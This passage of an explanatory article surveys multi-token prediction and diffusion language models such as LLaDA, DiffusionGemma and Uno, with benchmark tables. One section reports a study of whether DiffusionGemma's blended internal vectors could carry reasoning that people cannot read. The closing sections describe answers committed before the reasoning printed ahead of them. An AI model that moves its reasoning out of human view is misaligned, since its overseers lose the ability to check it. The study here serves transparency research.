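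Bachmann and Nagarajan checked this explanation in two ways. When they gave a trained model the wrong first node, it followed that arm to the wrong end. They also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the earlier tokens of the correct answer with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the question. Some models could then learn the first node, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently.

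### Two future tokens instead of one

Parallel prediction heads also have to predict later nodes without seeing the ones in between. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with such heads on star graphs with two arms and five nodes on each path. The next-token model stayed at 50% accuracy, the score for picking an arm at random, however much training data it had. Training on two future tokens was enough to reach 100% with half a million examples.

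At test time, every model generated one token at a time using only its first head, so the gain must come from what the trunk had learned.

Disabling the shortcut might fully explain this result. To check, Huang and colleagues built a binary tree, in which every node along the path has two outgoing edges. Knowing the correct previous node still narrows the options, but it no longer determines the next node. Next-token models learned this task and improved with more data and parameters. Multi-token models were still better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. With enough data, a large next-token model may memorize the possible trees, so the comparison is most informative at smaller scales.

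The researchers then tried two more realistic puzzles. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example making 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97. One solution is (97 − 40) / (14 − 11), and a model that begins with the wrong pair may be unable to recover. In 3-SAT, it has to choose true or false for each variable so that a long list of conditions all hold. A value that satisfies one condition can make another impossible. These are the percentages of test puzzles solved:

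| Future tokens in training | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large, but on Countdown seven-token training adds less than five percentage points. Models trained on next-token prediction already solved most of the Countdown puzzles, although these too seem to require a plan before the first token. More lookahead doesn't always help, since training on three tokens worked better than training on four on both tasks. The networks were small and specialized, with 85 million parameters for Countdown and 5.3 million for 3-SAT, and neither was trained on ordinary text.

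The star-graph result may depend on the set-up. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) report that multi-token models of both the parallel and the DeepSeek design failed on some star graphs, as did next-token models.

### Working backwards from the goal

Huang and colleagues also worked out mathematically how a very small two-layer network can solve the puzzle. Their example is the graph above, which the network receives as ten tokens: 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3. The first eight are the four edges, with two tokens for each, the ninth is the goal, and the tenth is the start. The network must output 6.

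1. In layer 1, each position copies the token just before it. The last position therefore picks up the goal, 0. The position of the 0 in the edge "6, 0" picks up 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position searches the edge list for the goal and finds that same 0. A learned penalty stops it from matching the 0 in the question.
3. It reads what layer 1 stored there, which is 6, and outputs it.

This network can represent the solution under either objective, but the two objectives push its first layer in opposite directions. The extra head has to predict the token two steps ahead, which on such a short path is the goal. The goal always sits just before the last token of the input, so the head's loss directly rewards layer 1 for attending one position back. In the simplified network, the gradient from this loss reaches layer 1 without passing through layer 2, which Huang and colleagues call gradient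 decoupling. Once layer 1 has converged, layer 2 only has to learn a simple matching problem.

Under next-token training, layer 1 receives its gradient only through layer 2, which at the start of training averages over all ten input positions. The correct answer, 6, is somewhere in the edge list but never in the position just before the last token. Training therefore spreads layer 1's attention over the edge list and away from the goal. The expected gradient on the weight for attending one position back is proportional to 1/100 − 1/648, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers the weight that the solution needs.

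The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the layers are trained one after the other and that the extra head reads layer 1 directly, whereas an ordinary transformer adds the outputs of its layers together. The circuit is also incomplete. After writing 6, it outputs 6 again instead of 0, and the training signal that should correct this mistake is almost zero. So the theory explains how the network learns the difficult choice, but not how it finishes the path.

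A larger experiment suggests that something similar happens in a standard network. On graphs with five arms, an eight-layer transformer trained on the next token got 97% of its training examples right but only 20% of new ones, which is again the score for guessing an arm. When trained on three future tokens, it got 100% on both. When choosing the first node, the next-token model attended mainly to the start, and the multi-token model attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4. Attention maps show where a network reads from, but they don't prove that its choice depends on what it reads.

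In the small network, a state that represents the end of the answer helps produce the beginning, much as a rhyme word can shape the line before it. However, the goal is also given in the question, so the network can look it up there without knowing about any choice of its own. A case in which the model had to choose the ending itself would be more interesting.

### Do the internal states look different?

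In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied networks that had learned to navigate graphs with 100 nodes. They compared each network's final-layer states in pairs of situations where the next token differed but the token after it was the same. Two-token training made states that led to the same place more similar. On a scale where 0 means no more similar than random pairs, the score rose from 0.027 with next-token training to 0.210 with two-token training on random graphs, and from −0.005 to 0.214 on street maps.

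Some of this is to be expected, because the later predictions are made from the same state that the researchers compared. Training on several future tokens can also teach a model false steps. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple linear model on just two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Two-token training strengthened the connection from A to D, although that step never appeared in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so learning that A is two steps from E also favoured the false route through D. A network can therefore get better at predicting where a sequence will end while getting worse at predicting the steps in between.

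Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found much smaller differences. On the artificial grammar, training on four tokens only slightly slowed the rate at which the prompt states lost their relation to later tokens. On short paths, the two kinds of model behaved similarly, and next-token training was slightly more accurate, at 92% against 88%. On longer paths, two-token training raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, but information inside the model was spread only a little more evenly over the later nodes. The researchers conclude that there are no consistent differences. Their measure compares each value with the largest in the same analysis, so it shows how information is distributed over later tokens better than the total amount.

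They also checked whether the models' states carried information about a correct path that the model didn't write. Each puzzle had two correct paths and at least one decoy. On long paths, the next-token model's states shared 1.45 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a decoy, compared with 1.82 times for the multi-token model. On short paths, the next-token model had the higher ratio, 7.60 compared with 6.29. So when a probe finds a later word in a model's state, the word may belong to an answer that the model could give but won't.

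Both comparisons use artificial tasks. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also examined a model of ordinary web text, but they trained it only to predict the next token, so their comparison of the two objectives doesn't cover natural language.

### Mixed results on ordinary language

There is more evidence on how multi-token models perform on natural text, and it is less favourable than the puzzle results. Zuhri and colleagues recount that in Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, multi-token prediction made small models worse at tasks such as coding. It began to help somewhere between one and three billion parameters. Predicting four tokens worked better for code than predicting eight, and results on standard language benchmarks were poor.

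Zuhri and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters on up to 104 billion tokens. At the largest size, parallel multi-token prediction scored below next-token prediction on seven of nine general benchmarks. The following table gives some of the scores, in percent, including results on mathematics and code tests after further training on those subjects. The last column shows the researchers' own method, which predicts the order of upcoming tokens.

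| Test, 7B models | Next token | Parallel heads | DeepSeek design | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 55.89 | 53.13 | 55.62 | 57.03 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 24.28 | 23.36 | 18.54 | 30.90 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 53.53 | 50.80 | 7.51 | 55.57 |
| MBPP (code, 16 attempts) | 44.64 | 45.66 | 39.01 | 48.46 |
| HumanEval (code, 16 attempts) | 36.21 | 35.21 | 24.58 | 34.48 |

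The DeepSeek design's score of 7.51 is so low that it probably reflects this particular training set-up, because DeepSeek used the design successfully in a far larger model. The comparison with parallel heads is uneven for a different reason. Zuhri and colleagues, like Gloeckle and colleagues, shortened the trunk to make room for the extra heads, so when only the first head is in use, the multi-token model is three layers shallower than the model it is compared with.

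But the missing layers can't be the whole explanation. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) also tested linear heads, which take no layers away from the trunk. At 1.3 billion parameters, the main head needed an average of 1.08 bits to encode each byte of new text after next-token training, 1.12 after two-token training and 1.19 after four-token training, where fewer bits is better. At three billion parameters, the figures were 1.03, 1.06 and 1.12. These models were trained on only about 1.7 billion tokens, so the results may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

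Aynetdinov and Akbik got better results by changing the number of tokens the model predicted during training. Starting with four tokens and dropping one at a time lowered the 1.19 figure by about 6%, but the result was still worse than next-token training. This schedule also removed nearly all the benefit for drafting, because the later heads stopped training early. Starting with one token and adding more kept most of the speed but improved the main head less.

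Models that read and write single bytes were an exception. When they were trained to predict four bytes at first and only one by the end, they matched or beat next-token models on several tests. Aynetdinov and Akbik suggest that small models can hold enough information about a few bytes but not about several whole words. Four bytes may be less than one word, so the improvement might come from looking a very short way ahead.

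### Predicting order, summaries or states

Zuhri and colleagues think multi-token prediction disappoints because exact later tokens are too hard to predict. In a small network with 16 heads, the loss rose steadily with distance, and the more distant heads also improved more slowly. The rising loss fits Teoh's finding that most of the signal reaching the trunk from such heads was noise. It doesn't by itself show that the heads do harm, because even a perfectly trained model often couldn't determine distant words from the text so far.

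Their alternative, token order prediction, trains the model to predict only which tokens will come sooner. For each position, the training program gives every token in the vocabulary a score of W − d, where W is the window size and d is the distance to the token's next appearance. Tokens that don't appear in the window get no weight. In "The cat sat on the mat", with a window of five, the scores after "The" are 4 for "cat", 3 for "sat", 2 for "on", 1 for "the" and 0 for "mat". A softmax turns these into target weights of about 64%, 23%, 9%, 3% and 1%. An extra output matrix learns to match these weights, alongside the ordinary next-token loss.

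The next token gets at least 63% of the weight regardless of the window's length, and the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each further token. Training therefore includes some lookahead but stays close to next-token prediction. The method adds no layers and keeps the trunk at its full depth. The seven-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the one trained on next-token prediction on seven of the nine general benchmarks, with the largest gain on TriviaQA, but did slightly worse on HumanEval.

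Huang and colleagues describe work by Mahajan and colleagues (2026) that trains models to predict a high-level summary of the upcoming text instead of future tokens. This target is closer to the gist a human speaker has in mind than to a list of exact words.

Zhong and colleagues instead try to correct the false routes in their navigation models by predicting internal states as well as tokens. Their network produces a state ĥ for each step ahead, and training adds a penalty for its distance from the state h that the trunk actually reaches at that step:

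L = L_tokens + 0.1 × Σ ‖ĥ − h‖² + 0.1 × Σ ‖ĥ − e‖²

Here e is the embedding of the correct token at that step, and the sums run over the steps beyond the next one. The method is meant to make the network represent a possible route to the later token as well as the token itself. When two routes had the same goal and the same next position, the method raised the similarity of their states from 0.44 to 0.46 on random graphs and from 0.32 to 0.38 on street maps. Zhong and colleagues also report fewer illegal shortcuts on artificial graphs and on real taxi routes in Manhattan.

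After training, Zhong and colleagues discard the layers that predict later states, and Zuhri and colleagues discard the matrix that ranks upcoming tokens. The finished models generate text with an ordinary next-token head, so any lookahead they gained is implicit in the trunk.

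## How does a diffusion language model write a passage out of order?

Most models trained to predict several future tokens still write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model works on a draft of a whole passage and can choose a later word before an earlier one. The idea comes partly from machine translation, where the network has the full source sentence from the start, so it depends less on writing the translation in order.

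### From parallel translation to diffusion

In *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Gu, Bradbury and colleagues built a network that produces every word of a translation at once. Like separate prediction heads, it could combine parts of two correct answers. Given "Thank you", it might mix the German "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" into "Danke Dank".

To fix this, Gu and colleagues first predicted how many German words each English token would produce. For "Thank", "you" and the full stop, the numbers might be 2, 0 and 1. They liken these numbers to the sentence-level plans in research on human speech. But the numbers fix only the translation's length and rough layout, so both German phrases still fit. They therefore also trained the network on translations from an autoregressive model, which tends to translate the same sentence the same way each time. In the best case,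 the new network came within 2 points of the autoregressive one on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) let the network revise its output. It predicts all the words, masks the ones with the lowest probabilities, predicts those again using the words that remain, and repeats. In one example, a German sentence about French troops was first translated as "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November." The second pass replaced eight of the twelve tokens and fixed the grammar. The third changed "departure" to "withdrawal" and "20 November", which the second pass had left unchanged, to "November 20th".

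In English-to-German translation, a single pass scored 18.05 BLEU, and 16.72% of the words were repetitions. Four passes scored 25.94 and cut repetitions to 1.07%. Ten passes scored 27.03, close to the 27.74 of a comparable autoregressive model.

Diffusion language models use a similar procedure, adapted from image generation, where a network learns to remove noise added to pictures during training. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first attempts to apply this to language to 2021. Those attempts replaced the gradual noise used for images with changes to whole tokens. By 2025, some models of this kind had billions of parameters. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, with eight billion parameters, from scratch. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive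 model, and retrained it to fill in masked tokens.

### Learning to fill gaps

LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which means that its noise consists of masks. Each training step works as follows.

1. The training program takes a text and picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a mask with probability t, independently of the others.
3. The network reads the result and gives probabilities for every masked position at once.
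4. The program computes the loss from the probabilities that the network gave to the missing tokens, and adjusts the weights.

For one text, the loss is

L = −(1/t) × Σ_{masked i} log p(x_i | x̃)

where x̃ is the text with its masks and x_i is the original token at position i. Suppose a six-word sentence has three masks, with t at 0.5, and the network gives the missing words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The logarithms add up to −1.02, so the loss is 2.04. The factor 1/t compensates for the smaller number of masks at low rates. Without it, texts with only a few gaps would count for very little.

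An ordinary language model prevents each position from using later ones, because otherwise it could copy the next token instead of predicting it. LLaDA doesn't need this restriction, since the tokens it has to predict are already masked. Its attention runs in both directions, so it can use words at the end of a sentence to fill a gap at the start.

Nie and colleagues explain that this loss is equivalent, on average, to training an autoregressive model on every possible order of the tokens. A six-token sentence has 720 possible orders, and LLaDA's training does not favor left to right over the others. In a test with 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, LLaDA supplied the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 82.7% and 34.3%. LLaDA's accuracy varied less with direction, and it was better than GPT-4o at supplying the previous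 line, but it was much worse at the usual task of supplying the next one.

Dream uses nearly the same loss, with two changes. Ye and colleagues kept Qwen2.5's arrangement, in which the internal state at one position predicts the token at the next, so that Dream could reuse what Qwen2.5 had learned. They also gave more weight to masks with visible words nearby, because those words provide more information about what is missing.

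### A six-word canvas

LLaDA starts with a sequence in which every position is masked. On each pass, the network predicts all the masked tokens, and the system keeps some predictions and masks the rest again. The simplest version chooses at random which predictions to keep. A version called low-confidence remasking keeps those with the highest probabilities.

Suppose a user asks where Ana went, and the canvas has six positions, which the system fills in three passes, keeping two new tokens per pass. The probabilities below are invented. For the destination, the network assigns 40% to New York, 35% to Los Angeles and 25% to Port Angeles. A square stands for a mask.

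| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Pass 1 predictions | She 0.95 | flew 0.50 | to 0.90 | New 0.40 | Angeles 0.60 | yesterday 0.55 |
| Canvas after pass 1 | She | □ | to | □ | □ | □ |
| Pass 2 predictions | | flew 0.80 | | New 0.40 | Angeles 0.60 | yesterday 0.55 |
| Canvas after pass 2 | She | flew | to | □ | Angeles | □ |
| Pass 3 predictions | | | | Los 0.58 | | yesterday 0.60 |
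| Canvas after pass 3 | She | flew | to | Los | Angeles | yesterday |

After the first pass, the most probable words for the name are "New Angeles", a familiar error when words are predicted separately. The system hasn't kept either word yet, so it can still avoid the error. In the second pass, it keeps "Angeles" before choosing the word to its left. That rules out "New" and leaves "Los" with a probability of 0.58 (0.35/0.60) and "Port" with 0.42.

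With one pass, the system would have kept every word it predicted and written "She flew to New Angeles yesterday". If it filled in one token per pass, it would need six passes but would never choose two words independently. More passes therefore make writing slower but reduce the risk of mismatched words.

The term "remasking" can be misleading, because LLaDA masks only predictions it has just made, and a token kept after one pass is permanent. If the third pass had shown "Angeles" to be a poor choice, the system could not have replaced it. *Mask-Predict* can mask any word again, including one it kept earlier, which is how "20 November" became "November 20th".

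The network also receives only the canvas from its previous pass. When the second pass begins, position 4 is a mask, with no record that the first pass gave "New" a probability of 0.40. The network has to compute the probabilities for that position again from the prompt and the words "She" and "to".

### Blocks from left to right

Filling in a long passage in any order takes a lot of computation. An autoregressive model can store its states for earlier tokens and reuse them, because nothing written later affects them. In LLaDA, each new word can change the state at every position, so the network has to process the whole passage on every pass. The system also has to choose the number of positions in advance.

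Block diffusion deals with both problems by dividing the text into blocks. The model finishes one block, in any order, before it starts the next:

p(x) = p(block 1) × p(block 2 | block 1) × p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) × …

This is an ordinary autoregressive model if each block is one token, and the procedure in the table if a single block covers the whole text. If the sentence about Ana were split into blocks of three words, the system would have to finish "She flew to" before it could choose "Angeles".

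LLaDA can also generate text in blocks, although its training did not use them. Nie and colleagues used blocks for the instruction-following version because they had padded short training answers with end-of-text tokens. The model assigned such high confidence to those tokens that low-confidence remasking produced far too many of them.

Blocks also limit how far ahead the draft extends. In a 256-token block, the canvas has proposals for the 255 tokens after the first position but none for the tokens after the last. Any information about the following block must be implicit in the network's states, as in a next-token model.

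### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma, an openly available block diffusion model, in June 2026. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the company made it by fine-tuning the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, using less than a tenth as many training tokens as the original model. Each block is a canvas of 256 tokens.

The canvas starts from random tokens and not from masks. During training, the program replaces tokens with others drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 262,000. A mask tells the network where a gap is, but a random token might be right or wrong, and the network has to work out which from the surrounding text. The loss therefore covers every position on the canvas. Generation has these steps:

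1. The network reads the prompt from left to right and stores its states.
2. The system fills the canvas with random tokens.
3. The network reads the whole canvas, in both directions, and gives probabilities for all 256 positions.
4. The system sharpens these probabilities, more strongly in later passes, and draws a candidate token for each position.
5. It ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one token has all the probability. Starting with the most certain, it keeps candidates until the entropies of those it has kept add up to more than 0.1.
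6. It replaces all the other tokens with new random ones and returns to step 3.

The limit in step 5 is strict. A position where the network gives one token a 98% probability and another 2% has an entropy of about 0.1, which almost uses up the allowance by itself. The limit protects against mismatched words, because a token that is nearly certain on its own cannot depend much on what the system draws elsewhere.

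The loop ends when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the most probable tokens are the same as on the previous pass, or after 48 passes. It takes about 12 passes on average. After the loop, the network makes one more pass to store its states for the finished text before starting the next canvas. That comes to roughly 20 tokens per pass.

According to the technical report, a token that the system keeps on one pass can still change on the next, because the network predicts every position again each time. In one arithmetic problem, the answer at the start of the canvas changed from −1 to −15 to the correct −25 as the working took shape after it. All 256 tokens become final together when the loop ends. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), describes the passes less precisely as "locking in correct tokens".

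The network needed a second stage of training before it could write well in few passes. After the first stage, which taught it to remove noise, it often started repeating itself when limited to 48 passes. Google then combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with training to reach those answers in fewer passes. This raised the average from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20 and added 10 points to the combined score on a science test and a coding test.

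### What passes from one step to the next

DiffusionGemma also carries over something that LLaDA discards. After each pass, the system uses the probabilities at every position to compute a weighted average of the tokens' embeddings:

s_i = Σ_v p_i(v) × e(v)

Here p_i(v) is the probability of token v at position i, and e(v) is its embedding. A small network transforms this average, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas at that position. Engineers call this self-conditioning.

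At position 4 in the sentence about Ana, the network is too uncertain to keep a word, so the system might overwrite that position with a random token such as "cheese". The next pass receives both "cheese" and a blend of 40% "New", 35% "Los" and 25% "Port", which preserves the alternatives even though none of them is on the canvas. The blend is still made separately for each position, so it does not record that "New" goes with "York".

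DiffusionGemma's explicit predictions about its upcoming words become part of the input for its next predictions, whereas MTP heads send only proposed tokens back to the trunk.

People can read the canvas but can't directly read the blended vectors, which are lists of numbers, so some of the model's reasoning might be hidden in them. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation the model can perform without passing through a state that people can read. This chain can be 28.6 times as long as in the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma came from if the vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if they are readable.

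Engels and colleagues tested which figure applies by keeping only the most probable tokens in each blend and making the rest uninformative. Keeping eight tokens per position, or only those with a probability above 0.03, was enough to preserve the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. In responses to 800 user prompts, most tokens above the probability threshold matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one, so a word could be probable before its exact place was clear.

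So the vectors seem to carry mainly a shortlist of words, as far as these tests can detect. The researchers warn that this depends on how Google designed and trained the model. Building each vector from token embeddings makes its content more likely to represent words, and a model without that step might carry information that is much harder to read.

### What the speed costs

DiffusionGemma can also run as an ordinary autoregressive model, with the same weights. This makes it possible to separate the cost of changing the weights from the cost of writing many tokens at once. These are some of the scores in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, all with the models allowed to reason before answering:

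| Test | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| BigBench EH (difficult reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service with tools) | 28.1 | 33.8 | 43.0 |
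| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

The Gemma 4 speed includes drafting with multi-token prediction. Generating one token at a time with the same weights recovers about 15 of the 19 points that DiffusionGemma loses on AIME, but only about 2 of the 8 it loses on LiveCodeBench. The comparison is imperfect because the model also writes longer answers in autoregressive mode, averaging 5,184 tokens against 4,001 on seven of the tests.

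A diffusion pass takes about 3.2 times as long as a pass that produces one token, but it yields about 20 tokens. This advantage depends on spare computing capacity. Ordinary generation catches up when a server handles around 32 requests at once, and is faster beyond that. According to the report, using so few passes also causes occasional stuttering, such as "the the the". Google recommends standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

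### Refining vectors instead of tokens

In continuous diffusion, the canvas contains no tokens until the end. Each position holds a list of numbers, which starts as random noise. The network estimates the embedding of the word that belongs there, and the system moves the numbers some of the way towards the estimate. In the notation of *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026), the noisy canvas is x_σ, where σ is the amount of noise, and the network's estimate D is the average clean canvas that could have produced it. In a simple version of the procedure, a step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ is

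x_{σ′} = D + (σ′/σ) × (x_σ − D)

If a step halves the noise, each position moves halfway to its estimate.

In a simple example, the vocabulary has two equally likely words whose embeddings are single numbers, with "mat" at 1 and "sofa" at −1. A position in the passage starts with the value 3 at noise level σ = 4. The evidence for "mat" is weak, and a perfect network would give it a probability of 0.59. The estimate is then 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × (−1), or about 0.19, and halving the noise moves the value to 1.59. The probability of "mat" is now 0.69, and two more halvings raise it to 0.88 and then 0.999. The system never randomly draws a word. The choice emerges gradually, and in this version the starting noise completely determines it.

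The method spread quickly in 2022. Dieleman recounts that researchers hoped to reuse techniques from image generation. By the end of 2023 nearly everyone had moved to masks and random tokens. One possible reason is that a May 2023 study found that a continuous model needed 64 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one. The final conversion into words can also go wrong if a vector ends up far from every real embedding. Dieleman describes a revival in 2026, after what he calls the approach's extinction.

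Every position in a continuous canvas can hold a state partway between two words for most of the process. People can read the canvas as a draft if the network gives token probabilities at each step, as DiffusionGemma does. Other networks produce only vectors, which the system matches to the nearest words at the end.

### Diffusion as a drafter for an autoregressive model

In September, *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Uno models, which use diffusion in a much more limited role. Each layer has two sets of weights. The main weights form an ordinary next-token model. The second set is a small group of adjustments, trained afterwards with the main weights frozen, that lets the network turn a block of random tokens into a draft in one pass.

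The main weights then check the draft by the same lossless rule as in speculative decoding. They also supply the first token of each draft, so that token is always accepted. If the second token is rejected, the main weights replace it, so the two passes, one for drafting and one for checking, still produce two tokens. If a draft of four tokens is accepted in full, the two passes produce five. In practice, drafts of four gave 1.8 tokens per pass on average, far below DiffusionGemma's 20, but with no loss of quality. An eight-billion-parameter Uno model ran about 2.2 times as fast as its own autoregressive version for a single request, and 1.5 times as fast with 64 requests at once.

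Uno does very little out of order. Each position in a draft can draw only on those before it, and the system makes just one denoising pass, so it never revises earlier words in light of later ones. Its drafts also affect only the speed of generation. In both respects Uno is closer to a model with MTP heads than to DiffusionGemma. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a newer family of models with an Uno version, states that the autoregressive weights alone define the distribution and the diffusion weights only draft tokens faster.

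Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a future version could run more denoising passes and switch off the check, if that ever produced better text than the autoregressive weights do. Diffusion would then help decide what the model writes, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### How diffusion models compare in 2026

In 2025, LLaDA roughly matched Meta's LLaMA3 8B. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against LLaMA3's 65.4, but it was worse at writing code. It had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for LLaMA3. It did not match the strongest models of its size. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which presents a successor, acknowledges that LLaDA was behind Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

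Diffusion models got their best results on puzzles. Dream solved 81% of a set of Sudoku puzzles, while Qwen2.5 7B solved 21%. On Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle where multi-token training also helped slightly, Dream solved 16% and Qwen 6.2%. These puzzles suit a model that can fill in the easy parts first. But diffusion models are not automatically good at them. DiffusionGemma solved no Sudoku puzzles until Google fine-tuned it on them, after which it solved 84.4%.

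The gap is widest on long tasks that require tool use. In tests by Sahoo and colleagues, DiffusionGemma fixed 18.7% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the smaller Uno model fixed 68.4%. The two models were trained on different data, so we can't attribute the whole difference to diffusion. DiffusionGemma did slightly better on one test of factual knowledge, scoring 17.7 to Uno's 14.3.

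Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, comes closer. In Google's tests, it beat Gemma 4 26B on AIME (91.7 to 88.3) and LiveCodeBench but scored much lower on BigBench EH (48.9 to 64.8). Gemma 4 26B is a mid-sized model, much less capable than the best autoregressive systems. Diffusion is now a practical way to get fast answers for a few users at a time, but the most capable language models still write from left to right.

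## When does a diffusion model settle what it will say?

A diffusion model's draft changes from pass to pass, and some parts stop changing long before others. Researchers have mostly studied tasks with a short final answer, such as a number, because it is easy to find in the draft and check. In LLaDA, the correct number may become the network's most probable prediction while its position is still masked, and the system may not keep it until much later.

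### The right answer halfway through

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tracked LLaDA-8B's most probable token at every position and noted when these predictions first matched the correct answer. They counted only responses that ended up correct. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the result depended heavily on how the system chose which predictions to keep:

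| Which predictions the system kept | Correct answer by a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| The most confident, in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with "Answer:" placed near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| A random choice, in one block of 256 tokens | 88.5% | 97.2% |

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, up to 99% of the answers appeared by the halfway step.

The highest figures are less impressive than they look, partly because random choice gives fewer correct responses. In responses of 128 tokens, LLaDA scored 63.8% on GSM8K when the system chose at random which predictions to keep and 71.3% when it kept the most confident ones. The two settings used different block lengths, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the random choice. A first match also doesn't show that the model has settled on an answer. On a test with four options, a prediction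 that kept changing would soon land on the right letter by luck.

Adding the word "Answer:" tripled the share of answers that appeared by the halfway step, even though the word gives no hint about the number. Much of the delay without it therefore seems to come from uncertainty about where in the text the answer will go.

Li and colleagues also found that answer tokens changed less often and stabilized earlier than the tokens in the working. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Halfway through generation, the text already ended with "The answer is 3", while the calculation 2/2 = 1 was still masked.

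### Stopping early

Stopping the process early is a stricter test, because the model then has to keep whatever answer it has. Li and colleagues built a stopping rule called Prophet.

1. On each pass, Prophet looks at the positions reserved for the answer. At each one, it subtracts the second-highest score from the highest, using the scores that softmax will turn into probabilities.
2. It averages these gaps over the answer positions.
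3. If the average reaches a threshold, it fills every remaining mask on the canvas with the most probable token and stops.

On most tests, the threshold is 7.5 in the first third of the process, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the last. Softmax turns a gap of g between two logits into a probability ratio of e^g, so for the process to stop in the first third, a one-token answer must be about 1,800 times as probable as the next most probable token. The required ratio falls to about 150 in the second third and 12 in the last.

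With slightly different thresholds on GSM8K, LLaDA scored 77.9% after an average of 160 passes, against 77.1% after the full 256. Dream solved 89% of a set of Sudoku puzzles with or without the rule, which cut the number of passes by a factor of 3.4. The saving was much smaller for code, where the rule cut LLaDA's passes on HumanEval by a factor of 1.2. Accuracy sometimes fell, as on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, where LLaDA's score dropped from 73.8% to 70.5%. The rule also works only when the position of the answer is known in advance, so it can't be used for most ordinary writing.

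Most wrong answers on GSM8K, by contrast, changed for the last time in the final fifth of the process, so the rule seldom stopped on one. This may partly reflect the use of short blocks, which leave a number at the end of the text undecided until late. If the system can keep any token at any time, a wrong answer can become permanent early.

### Answers that come before their reasons

In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) recorded when each token became permanent, or "committed". They call a response "answer-first" if its final answer commits before the median token of the reasoning printed ahead of it, when about half or more of that reasoning is still missing. Reasoning that commits after the answer is "backfill". In the robe problem, the missing calculation would be backfill if the 3 was already permanent.

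The main experiment on competition mathematics used problems from MATH-500, a canvas of 512 tokens and one new token per pass. LLaDA-8B committed the answer first in 73.9% of its responses. The answer typically became permanent 23% of the way through the process, while the middle of the reasoning became permanent at 50%. In a typical response, 77% of the reasoning was backfill.

On GSM8K, 15.9% of responses were answer-first when the instructions specified only how to present the final answer. Adding "Let's think step by step", a phrase people use to get a model to reason before it answers, raised the share to 24.5% and lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%.

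The researchers then ran the same network with a sampling rule that could keep a token only if it was within 16 positions of the leftmost mask. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 82.5% without the step-by-step instruction and 83.2% with it. Without the instruction, the restriction corrected 59.5% of the wrong answers that had been answer-first and 16.4% of the other wrong answers. One would expect this difference if early commitment was causing errors, although the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. On MATH-500, the restriction raised accuracy from 27.5% to 35.6% and eliminated answer-first responses. So the order in which a diffusion model writes depends on the sampling rule as well as the network.

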